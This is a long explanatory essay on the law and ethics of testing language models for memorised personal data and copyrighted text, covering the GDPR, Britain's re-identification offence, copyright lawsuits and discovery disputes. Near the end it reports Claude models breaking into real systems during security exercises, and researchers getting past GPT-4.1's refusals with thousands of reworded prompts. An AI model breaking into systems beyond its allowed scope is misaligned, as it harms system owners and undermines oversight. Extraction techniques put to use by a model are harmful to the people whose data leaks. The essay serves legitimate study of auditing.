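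The most useful exemption is from the duty to notify. A controller who obtains personal data from somewhere other than the data subject normally has to inform that person within a month. The researcher might have to find out who Marsh Heron is before informing her, which would be a worse intrusion than the test. Researchers are exempt if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the GDPR never requires a controller to identify someone merely to comply with it. Journalists have separate exemptions under national law. It is less clear whether a company's own testing team is doing "scientific research" and so qualifies for the research exemption.

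### When the provider has to report a breach

After the Vienna researcher tells the provider about the post, the provider may have a duty to report it. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, explains in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) that when someone extracts personal data from a model, the provider has to consider whether this is a data breach. If it is, and it is likely to put people at risk, the provider must notify the regulator within 72 hours. If the risk is high, it must inform the people concerned too. The CNIL also wants the provider to find out, where possible, whether anyone else has used the same weakness.

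A breach doesn't always mean that the provider did something wrong. The CNIL gives the example of a provider that analysed its model properly and concluded that it was anonymous, but was later proved wrong by an unforeseeable advance in extraction methods. In serious cases, though, the regulator may require the provider to retrain or remove the model. A provider therefore has a reason to dislike a tester's report even if the tester has done everything right, so testers should record when they send their reports.

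### The tests that regulators want to see

The GDPR restricts what a tester may do with personal data, but the regulators who enforce it also expect providers to run extraction tests. They expect this because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a provider that can show its model is anonymous avoids most of the GDPR's duties for that model.

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB set a demanding standard for this claim. Taking into account all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, two probabilities must be insignificant for every data subject:

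- the probability that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model; and
- the probability that someone obtains such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". If a model produces a woman's address once in a million tries, a single attacker who sends 230 prompts has about a 0.02 per cent chance of seeing it. If ten million people each send the same prompt once, the address should appear about ten times. Only the first figure looks insignificant, so the result depends on how many people use the model.

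The EDPB expects regulators to look at how often, how widely and how well the provider has tested its model. The attacks it lists include attribute and membership inference, regurgitation and model inversion, and it wants records of who ran each test, when and how. Withstanding a known attack shows resistance only to that attack. If a provider can't document effective measures, the regulator may conclude that the provider has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

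According to the CNIL, the provider of a model trained on personal data will need to test it by attacking it "in most cases". Warning signs include names, exact birth dates, duplicates and unusual records in the training data, and successful attacks on similar models. A language model trained on unedited web text needs testing. A company that claims its filters make the finished system safe, even though the model isn't anonymous, always has to test that system.

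The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed the patients' names. Simple prompts reveal personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the reports are just as easy to extract, or it can continue with harder attacks to find out whether they are. Stopping early exposes fewer people's data to the testers but leaves the hospital with stricter precautions to take.

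The CNIL is also working with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners on PANAME, a software library for testing whether a model processes personal data.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, regulators can order a provider to hand over information, and they can audit its processing and obtain access to its equipment, so they don't have to rely on what it chooses to test. The EDPB's opinion confirms that they may investigate individual AI models. Although Marsh Heron can't make a provider search its model for her post, she can complain to a regulator with the power to require that search.

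### Whether the weights are personal data

Before the EDPB published its opinion, Hamburg's privacy regulator had taken a very different position. In a July 2024 discussion paper, it argued that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, and that a fragment of a name carries no information about anyone. The regulator accepted that models sometimes output personal data from their training, but it did not think this proved that the models store it. It also pointed out that extracting the data can take disproportionate effort. On this view, people have rights over a chatbot's prompts and replies, but not over the model behind it.

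The argument about tokens is weak for memorised text. A single token may be meaningless, but a model that assigns a very high probability to a whole address has also stored the order of the tokens, and that order makes them an address. The EDPB rejects the general claim and wants regulators to decide case by case. It says personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even when nobody designed the model to reveal it.

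Hamburg's position avoids a practical problem, though. Because the EDPB's standard must hold for every data subject, one memorised address is enough to make a model with billions of weights non-anonymous. The CNIL says that others who handle or use such a model also have GDPR duties. A researcher who downloads a large open model may therefore be responsible for personal data about unknown people before sending any prompts. It is hard to see how the researcher could inform those people or let them correct their data.

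The disagreement matters less for the output of a test, because Hamburg also treats a reply containing someone's address as personal data. The Vienna researcher therefore has the same duties on either view. The disagreement matters more to the provider, which on Hamburg's view wouldn't have to test the model to show that it is anonymous.

The EDPB's 2026 draft guidance can also be applied to predictions that are not copies. Suppose a chatbot says that Marsh Heron's test was probably positive. This could come from her memorised post or be a guess based on similar posts. The EDPB suggests comparing what one can infer about a person with and without their records in the original data. If the prediction is equally good without them, it comes from knowledge about people in general and doesn't make the source personal data, though the prediction itself is still personal data about her. LiRA makes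 much the same comparison to detect whether a record was in the training data.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission has proposed to amend the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to state that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if someone who might receive it later could. In February the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that this would narrow the law beyond what the Court of Justice had decided.

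The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the current definition of personal data and add an article on when data with coded names is personal, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (*Digital Rulebook*, 2026). But the campaign group noyb contends that the new text would in practice put many user IDs and similar codes outside the GDPR (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*).

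This dispute makes little difference to most memorisation tests, because names and home addresses are personal data under any of these versions. A username is less clear, but a tester who can find Marsh Heron's other posts with a web search could probably identify her.

Other parts of the package could affect testers more. Lewis Silkin reports that companies would have to notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. A provider might therefore not have to report that a model had revealed one old phone number. The package would also define scientific research and add some exemptions for it.

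Another new article deals with legitimate interest in AI. The Paypers reports noyb's view that companies using or training AI would be presumed to have an overriding interest. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* describes a more limited text, under which developing or running AI would not in itself be a legitimate interest and a company would still have to justify its use of the data. On either reading, the article is about developing and operating AI, so it would more clearly help a provider testing its own model than an outsider.

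None of this is law yet. In late November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament adopted its own position.

### The British offence of re-identification

In Britain, section 171 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it a criminal offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller who de-identified it. The offence was written partly with testers in mind, and the penalty is a fine. Data is de-identified if someone has processed it so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person "without more".

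Section 172 sets out the conditions of a defence for people who test whether de-identification works. The French hospital example, moved to London, shows how the two sections interact. A tester extracts a medical report from the hospital's model. The report does not name the patient, but the tester works out who the patient is.

| What the act asks | The hospital case |
|---|---|
| **The offence** | |
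| Was the information de-identified personal data? | Yes, the hospital had removed the names |
| Did the tester re-identify it? | Yes, by linking the report to a patient |
| Did the tester act knowingly or recklessly? | Yes, since finding the patient was the aim |
| Did the controller consent? | Only if the hospital agreed to the test |
| **The testing defence** | |
| Was the aim to test the de-identification? | Yes |
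| Did the tester avoid any intention to cause or threaten damage or distress? | Yes, unless the tester wanted to blackmail or embarrass someone |
| Did the tester reasonably believe that re-identification was in the public interest? | Probably, if patients faced a real risk |
| Did the tester notify the hospital or the Information Commissioner? | Required without undue delay, and within 72 hours where feasible |

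The tester must prove that they met all four conditions of the defence. Other defences include a reasonable belief that the patient consented or would have consented. Another protects people who re-identify data to publish journalism or academic work, if they reasonably believe the re-identification is in the public interest. Anyone who goes on to process unlawfully re-identified data commits a separate offence.

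In one respect, this law gives a provider's permission more weight than the GDPR does. If the controller who removed the names agrees to the test, there is no offence under section 171, even if the patient objects. The agreement has to come from that controller, so if the hospital had built its system on another company's model, that company's consent would not be enough for the reports. The tester would still need a lawful basis for handling the patient's data under Britain's version of the GDPR.

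An ordinary chatbot's weights are much less clearly de-identified data. One could argue that they are, because nobody can read a name in a list of numbers without a further step, such as sending a prompt, and the act's definition doesn't require that anyone meant to protect privacy. But on that reading, a customer could re-identify a person by asking the chatbot a question, and the provider would be the controller "responsible for de-identifying" text whose names it never tried to remove.

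A court would probably prefer a narrower reading, especially of a criminal law. If a provider trains on a web page that contains a woman's name and address, and the model reproduces both, the output attributes the address to her just as the page did, so the tester hasn't undone any protection. Unlike that page, Marsh Heron's post hides her name, but she hid it herself. A tester who identifies her may seriously breach her privacy without committing this offence.

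The narrow reading also makes the testing defence less useful. Someone who measures how many addresses a chatbot has memorised isn't testing de-identification, so the defence doesn't cover them, but they probably don't need it. The defence is still a useful model for other laws because it lets people test without the controller's advance consent and sets a deadline for reporting what they find.

### Is verbatim leakage a minor risk?

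Mireshghallah and Li, who think researchers worry too much about memorisation, count regurgitation as only one of five kinds of privacy incident. The other four are users' chats being exposed, agents passing on private documents, models inferring personal facts, and tools assembling scattered public information about someone.

More than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok became accessible through public links, and more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details turned up on criminal marketplaces. Both figures are far higher than the number of training examples that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT, and many of those examples contained no personal information. Memorised web text was also often public already, whereas people tell chatbots things they have never published.

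These numbers don't show which problem is bigger. A leaked conversation may contain nothing more sensitive than a recipe, and the number of texts that researchers extract depends on how much they spend. Public text can also become more harmful once a model has memorised it. If Marsh Heron deletes her post, the forum can remove the page within minutes, but the model's provider may have no easy way to remove the text from the weights. Someone who has moved to escape a violent partner has good reason to worry about a single memorised address, even if such leaks are rare.

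If verbatim leakage does little harm, then a careful test that briefly exposes a few public addresses does little harm too. But the test is also less useful, which weakens the case for intruding on anyone. It makes sense for testers to concentrate on information that would hurt people if it came out, and to use invented texts to study how models memorise in general.

The two risks also overlap, because providers train on users' conversations. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic changed its consumer policy in September 2025 so that it trains on chats unless the user opts out, and OpenAI and Google already used many consumers' chats by default. A model could therefore memorise something a user has told only a chatbot. An outside tester would struggle to detect this, because they would have no public copy to compare with the output. The provider has the original conversations, and a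 regulator could use Article 58 to make it check the output against them.

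## Copyrighted text and testing for a lawsuit

When a chatbot recites a page of a novel during a test, a copy of the page appears on the tester's screen. The model's weights may contain another copy, made during training. If they don't, the provider can argue that the tester made the only copy by asking for it.

### Is there a copy in the weights?

In US copyright law, a copy is an object that holds a work in a form people can read or reproduce, with a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model fits this definition if someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact version of a substantial part of a training text. In their view, the provider makes that copy during training, and a prompt later produces a second one in the output.

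The statute also covers methods "now known or later developed", so a model could hold a copy that nobody yet knows how to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in AD 79. The text was in the scrolls all along, but they were too fragile to unroll, and scholars have only recently read text inside them with scans and machine learning.

A copy in the weights is not necessarily an infringement. US law permits some copying without a licence as fair use. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that courts have often accepted that this covers copies that a computer stores but never shows to anyone.

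The second copy, in the output, is harder to attribute. In 2008 the federal appeal court that covers New York held that when a cable company's customers recorded programmes on its machines, the customers made the copies, not the company. A provider could similarly argue that a tester who prompts a model makes the copy in its output. But Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison with a video recorder. A recorder copies whatever its user selects, and they think a model is not that kind of neutral tool.

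Cooper has since returned to the question of the first copy with the law professor Mark Lemley, in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). They point out that copyright law has never had to decide whether something that might or might not output a work is a copy of it. They think that under current law, courts will most likely find a copy of a particular work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they call unsatisfying as policy. No US court had ruled on the point when they wrote. Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

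If they are right, it matters legally how hard the text is to extract. Suppose one model produces a page once in ten tries and another produces it once in ten million. Both may well contain a copy under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, but probably only the first does under Lemley and Cooper's prediction. A tester who reports only that the page came out therefore omits what the court most needs to know, including the number of attempts and the length of the prompt. It is also unclear whether a court would consider the model alone or the whole production system, including its filters.

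### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Two European courts reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025.

The collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November the court largely ruled for GEMA. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* explains that the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this memorisation is itself a reproduction under copyright law.

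The court rejected OpenAI's argument that users are responsible for outputs because the models produce nothing until someone types a prompt. OpenAI had chosen the training data and had designed and operated the models, and the prompts were so simple that they contributed little to the result. This reasoning helps a tester who types an ordinary question, but it may not help one who needs a thousand carefully worded prompts to get a verse. A provider could argue that such a tester, unlike GEMA, had largely determined the output.

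The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in outputs. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). OpenAI also has to pay damages and disclose how much it reproduced and earned. The court recognised that removing a text from a trained model is hard but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements, as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes.

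In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its main claims, including those about outputs. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November the High Court held that something intangible, such as a model, can in principle be an infringing article. But it found that this model was not an infringing copy because the weights did not reproduce Getty's images, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*.

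The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that anyone could get the lyrics from ChatGPT, while the London court found that the image model's weights held no images. If a test had recovered Getty's photographs nearly unchanged, the London court would have had a harder question to decide.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the case went to Munich's Higher Regional Court. The European Union's Court of Justice may also affect the outcome. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges pointed to C-250/25, a Hungarian case that raises questions about the same EU rules.

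In December 2025 the London judge allowed Getty to appeal, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending in *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd*. Getty now argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025) in Press Gazette. If Getty wins on that argument, importing some models would be unlawful, but the decision would not establish that they contain anyone's pictures.

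### What a tester may copy

Testing a model on a novel involves copying at several steps. The tester needs a copy of the book for comparison, receives text from the model, may store both and may publish some of the text. Authors who test their own books, or have someone else do it, have no copyright problem with these steps. Other testers need an exception to copyright, and a defence for one step may not cover another.

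In the United States that exception is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the work. A researcher who measures memorisation uses the whole novel, and a novel is a creative work, so the second and third factors weigh against fair use. But the purpose is to learn about the model, and comparing the novel with a chatbot's replies gives nobody a reason not to buy it.

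A 2009 appeal court decision supports this. The court found that a plagiarism-detection company made fair use of student essays when it stored complete copies so that its software could compare later essays with them. A tester does something similar when comparing a chatbot's output with stored text. The argument would not extend to posting the recovered novel online, where people could read it for free.

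The source of the comparison copy may matter too. Many researchers have used the pirated copies in Books3. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a judge held that training on books and scanning books the company had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Sag (2026), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports OpenAI's fair-use defence and argues that getting texts from an unsavoury source bears on market harm and isn't a separate use. A tester can avoid this dispute by buying the book and scanning it.

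European law has narrower exceptions. One covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts to find patterns, trends and other information. Anyone in the EU may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. Universities and other research organisations can ignore the opt-out when doing scientific research. Britain has a similar exception for non-commercial research.

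Calculating what share of a novel a model can reproduce fits this description well. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports the court's ruling that Germany's text-mining exception covers neither memorised lyrics nor their output. But that case concerned a provider whose product kept the lyrics and showed them to users. A tester who makes temporary copies to compute a score has a much better claim to the exception. It is less certain whether a tester has "lawful access" to a page that the provider never had the right to reproduce through its model.

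The text-mining exception does not let the tester publish the text. The tester can instead rely on the right to quote published works for purposes such as criticism, provided the quotation is acknowledged and no longer than the purpose requires. The usual minimum for claiming memorisation is 50 tokens. Three excerpts of that length make up just over 0.1 per cent of a 100,000-word novel, which is short for a quotation but enough to show readers what the model did.

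Publishing scores instead of text is safer still. A statement such as "The model reproduced 42 per cent of this novel" contains none of the novel's wording, and copyright does not protect facts. Readers can't check a percentage on its own, so the tester can also give the edition, the model version, the settings and the position in the book of each prompt and match. Anyone with the same edition could then repeat the test without the tester distributing any of the text.

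### From "hacking" to a court order

Plaintiffs usually begin with an ordinary account, as other outsiders do. The *New York Times* attached examples of copied articles to its complaint against OpenAI in December 2023. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate articles or picked its examples from many attempts. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI alleged that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples. The newspaper answered that it had simply used OpenAI's product to look for evidence of copying.

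The word "hack" later came up in evidence against OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence*, the publishers cite a message in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice" when he heard that employees had found a "hack" around the *New York Times*'s paywall.

A lawsuit can give a tester access that no customer has. During discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence, a US court can order each side to hand over relevant material. The order replaces the provider's consent, but it covers only the material and people it names, and usually restricts what those people may publish. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in a related case brought by authors, a court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset under a security protocol.

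In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data. The court therefore ordered it to set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in which experts for the *Times* and the other news publishers in the case could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers' access began in a single room in San Francisco.

In a motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say that OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

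The publishers also wanted to know what ChatGPT had told real users. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million. Citing its users' privacy, OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. The court rejected that offer and ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

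The order makes sense because, as the National Law Review points out, a party can't check the result if its opponent controls the search tool and decides what counts as a match. But it also lets lawyers and experts search millions of conversations from people who never agreed to this.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against regurgitating books and articles. Without such logs, a low rate of regurgitation might show only that the filter works.

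In July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued. They say it also replaced more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The first version of the sample they received had 19 billion redactions, and the judge called it "unusable". They also allege that OpenAI could search its logs all along and had told the court otherwise. Much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version of the filing, so outsiders can't judge most of these allegations.

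### Counting regurgitation in 20 million chats

Regurgitation is rare in ordinary use, so measuring it takes a very large sample. *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing over song lyrics, shows how a court can choose the size. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) starts from an expected share of relevant records, p, and an acceptable margin of error, r, as a fraction of p. The standard formula for the sample size is

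n = z² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Both sides accepted a p of 0.00006, or six records in 100,000. Anthropic proposed a margin of 25 per cent, which requires about a million records. The music publishers wanted 5 per cent, which requires about 26 million. The judge chose 11.3 per cent and ordered five million, in which one would expect about 300 relevant records.

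In the *Times* case, OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012 per cent. By the same formula, the margin of error is about 40 per cent, so the true rate probably corresponds to somewhere between 14 and 34 instances. That is still very few. Most of the published figures come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also describes tests that tried to force regurgitation:

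| Who tested | What they did | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim instances |
| OpenAI's expert | Collected over 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | None |
| OpenAI's expert | Sent over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | An average of 2.3% of each work's content |
| Publishers' experts | Sent over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models or with special settings | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

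The publishers' own searches of conversation logs gave rates of 0.00011 per cent or less, and the longest passage anyone found had 43 words. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts the rate for books at no more than 0.00007 per cent.

These figures are good evidence that ChatGPT's users seldom receive copied articles, but they don't show how much the models have memorised. The rate covers all conversations, including those about recipes or homework. How often people got an article when they asked for one would be more informative. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim instances. If the deleted conversations differed from the rest, a larger sample would not correct the error.

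The forced tests have limits too. In OpenAI's second study, the prompts were "about" the works. A question about an article is unlikely to bring out its text, so a prefix test would have been more informative. The 250 million prompts in the publishers' study are less extreme than they sound, because the case involves 10.8 million works. Spread evenly, that is about 23 prompts per work, though the experts may have tested fewer works more intensively. One per cent of 10.8 million is 108,000 articles, so a low percentage need not mean a small amount of text.

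PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI compares its figures with the Google Books case. In that case, a court found fair use even though a determined searcher might have been able to piece together 16 per cent of a book from the short extracts Google displayed. The comparison concerns what users can obtain and how that harms the market. It is less relevant to whether the weights contain a copy, because Google openly kept complete scans on its servers.

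Sag wants courts to judge outputs "under realistic conditions". That is a sensible standard for market harm, which depends on what users do. But a successful extraction is evidence that the model has stored an article, however unusual the prompt, provided that the prompt didn't supply the text. The two sides' experts have largely been answering different questions, one about market harm and the other about storage.

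In September 2026, OpenAI and the publishers asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and the US government supports OpenAI on fair use. On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). A decision in 2026 already seemed less likely when the parties asked for more time in March, according to *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The publishers' motion covers only training (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026), so even if they win, the court may leave the dispute over outputs for later.

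### When plaintiffs must show their failures

OpenAI's complaint about cherry-picked examples raises a real problem, whether or not its complaint about hacking is justified. Suppose an investigator shows a court 20 prompts that made a chatbot recite lyrics. The court cannot tell from those examples how many prompts the investigator tried. If the total was 25, the success rate is 80 per cent and an ordinary user could easily do the same, but if it was 20,000, the rate is 0.1 per cent.

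If a model writes 400 consecutive words of a novel that the prompt did not contain, it has memorised them, even if 20,000 earlier prompts produced none of the text. The failed prompts help show how easy the text is to extract, which Lemley and Cooper predict may decide whether the model contains a copy at all. When the matches are short, failed prompts also help show whether the model memorised anything. Cooper raised this as one objection to the fine-tuning study that some plaintiffs wanted to cite.

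US law protects work product, the material that lawyers prepare for a case, so courts do not automatically order plaintiffs to disclose everything. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors attached prompts and ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint. OpenAI also asked for the unsuccessful prompts. A magistrate judge agreed, reasoning that these would help OpenAI scrutinise the successful ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024).

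The district judge reversed this in August 2024. The authors' lawyers had written the prompts, so disclosing them would reveal how the lawyers thought about the case, and OpenAI had not shown a compelling need to see them. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that the authors had to disclose only the prompts, outputs and account settings behind the results in their complaint.

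*Concord v. Anthropic* began the same way. By May 2025 the music publishers had handed over the 4,659 prompts and outputs they relied on, and the court refused Anthropic's request for all the others. It left open whether Anthropic could make narrower requests once it was clear what the publishers would try to prove.

They then said that their investigators would testify that they had obtained lyrics despite Claude's safeguards, with prompts that "anyone could do". In December 2025 the court ruled that Anthropic must be able to test that claim. It treated the different sets of prompts as follows, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025):

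| Prompts | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|
| Sent by investigators and client witnesses after the suit began | All prompts and outputs, including failures and prompts that lawyers had drafted for them |
| Written by lawyers and not passed to those witnesses | Not the prompts themselves |
| Sent before the suit | Counts of successes, refusals and other results, but not the prompts |
| The publishers' own prompts in the five-million-record sample | The same kinds of counts |

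The judge reasoned that a party "supplying the numerator" has to let the other side learn the denominator. The distortion in the last row is less obvious. A random sample of a chatbot's traffic can include the plaintiffs' own tests, and unless someone separates them out, ordinary users will appear to ask for lyrics more often than they do.

The compromise is reasonable for a trial. Counts show the success rate without disclosing the lawyers' thinking, and a witness who claims that something is easy has to show how hard it was. But counts don't show whether the successful prompts were ordinary questions or elaborate ones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised a similar issue in March 2026, when it asked for the prompts behind the *Times*'s original examples and for permission to question the consultant who worked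 on them.

A provider can hide unfavourable results too. If, as the publishers allege, OpenAI searched its logs for their articles and kept the results to itself, the court did not have the full set of results from OpenAI either. A provider's failure to find regurgitation is also weak evidence unless others can see which models, filters and prompts it used.

Disclosure doesn't help if the test is badly designed. The Indian news agency ANI gave the Delhi High Court several ChatGPT outputs as evidence that the models had stored its articles. According to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*, most of those articles dated from August and September 2024, after the models' training data ended. The judge provisionally concluded that ChatGPT had found the information on the web. ANI had also told the model to reproduce articles "exactly" but still had no verbatim copy to show. The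 court refused a preliminary injunction but will consider the question of stored text again in the main proceedings. ANI could have avoided the date problem by comparing the articles' dates with the end of the training data.

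## Telling an audit from exploitation

A rule that a probe is authorised if and only if the provider consents to it would allow some tests that are plainly wrong and forbid others that are reasonable. OpenAI was relying on this rule when it alleged that the *New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products. The rule is easy to apply, though, because a tester can check for written permission before starting and a court can look for it later.

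### What the provider's consent leaves out

Suppose a provider hires a firm to count the home addresses that its chatbot will reveal, and lets the firm sell the list to debt collectors. The people on the list have not consented to the count or the sale, although the provider has agreed to both.

The rule is defensible if it covers only access. On that reading, the firm was authorised to run the test and did wrong only by selling the list, much as a locksmith with permission to enter a house can still steal from it. But a rule about access doesn't settle whether the firm may collect the addresses at all, which is what matters to the people who live there.

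Security researchers have long dealt with missing consent. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted the ethics of medical research to computing, setting out four principles: respect for persons, which normally means informed consent; beneficence, which means weighing harms against benefits; justice in choosing whom to study; and respect for law and the public interest. The principles apply to any computing research that could harm people, even people who are not its subjects, so they suit memorisation testing, in which researchers study a model but may expose a stranger's personal information.

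*The Menlo Report* accepts that a network provider may sometimes consent on behalf of its customers, when a researcher can't practicably ask each of them. The provider's authority comes from its relationship with those customers, but a chatbot provider has no such relationship with Marsh Heron, the invented patient whose forum post it scraped, so it can't consent for her on this basis. This argument is stronger for text that customers typed into the chatbot.

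An independent review can partly replace her consent. Under US rules for federally funded research, an ethics board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and people receive information afterwards where appropriate. Dittrich and colleagues give the example of a network of hijacked home computers, whose hundreds of thousands of owners no researcher could realistically contact. Getting consent for an open-ended memorisation test is impracticable for a similar reason. Whether the test poses only minimal risk depends mostly on what the tester does with the replies.

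A waiver doesn't remove legal liability. Dittrich and colleagues concede that ethics boards may lack the technical knowledge to recognise a risky computing study. A board might approve a test without much thought because the training text came from the public web, but data that identifies people may not qualify for the usual exemption for public data, even if anyone can look it up. Many bug bounty hunters and journalists have no ethics board to ask.

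### Tests that don't need the provider's consent

When a provider publishes a model's weights, it can no longer choose who tests the model or approve their questions, though one could call the licence a kind of advance consent. Other tests go ahead against the provider's wishes. The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, and a US court can order a provider to let its opponents search its training data.

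Marsh Heron might also want to know whether a chatbot recites her post. If she types in its first sentence, she is asking for words she wrote about herself. The provider may be entitled to close her account, but its objection wouldn't make her question exploitation.

A test is therefore authorised only if the tester's access, handling of the output and conduct are all proper. Permission for access can come from the provider, a licence, a statute or a court order. Permission to handle the text has to come from the data subject, the rightsholder or a legal exception. No permission given in advance can guarantee that the tester will behave properly.

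Seven factors help to judge whether a test is an audit or exploitation, though none is reliable alone: the tester's purpose, the means used, the choice of target, how much text the tester takes, what they keep, whom they tell and what they publish.

### Purpose and means

An audit should answer a question that matters to someone other than the tester. *The Menlo Report* advises weighing the risks to individuals against the benefits to society rather than to the researcher. But purposes are often mixed. A novelist who tests a chatbot to win damages is acting in her own interest, but she may still produce the best public evidence of what the model has stored.

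A more serious problem is that nobody can observe a purpose directly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises, apparently because they took those systems for part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said they believed. Anthropic had the models' written reasoning and could study their internal values, whereas a provider that sees only a stranger's prompts has much less evidence of their purpose.

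Conduct can still be evidence of purpose. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an audit after seeing the conduct = odds before × P(conduct | auditor) / P(conduct | exploiter)

Agreeing to let a university run the prompts and keep all the replies is much stronger evidence of an audit than claiming to do research. Anyone can make that claim, but someone who wants the memorised addresses can't accept an arrangement that withholds them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 95 per cent of auditors and 80 per cent of exploiters would say they were doing research. Hearing this raises the odds of an audit by a factor of only about 1.2. If 80 per cent of auditors but only 2 per cent of exploiters would agree to the university arrangement, their agreement raises the odds 40-fold.

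Definitions of good faith partly reflect this. Like the Justice Department's, the one that IBM uses covers conduct as well as purpose.

A tester should use the least intrusive method that can answer the question. Finding out what a model has memorised almost never requires stolen passwords or other customers' files, but it sometimes requires getting past a refusal. Ahmed and colleagues sent 5,179 altered versions of one instruction before GPT-4.1 began to continue *Harry Potter*. If they had stopped at the first refusal, they would not have found out whether the model had memorised the book.

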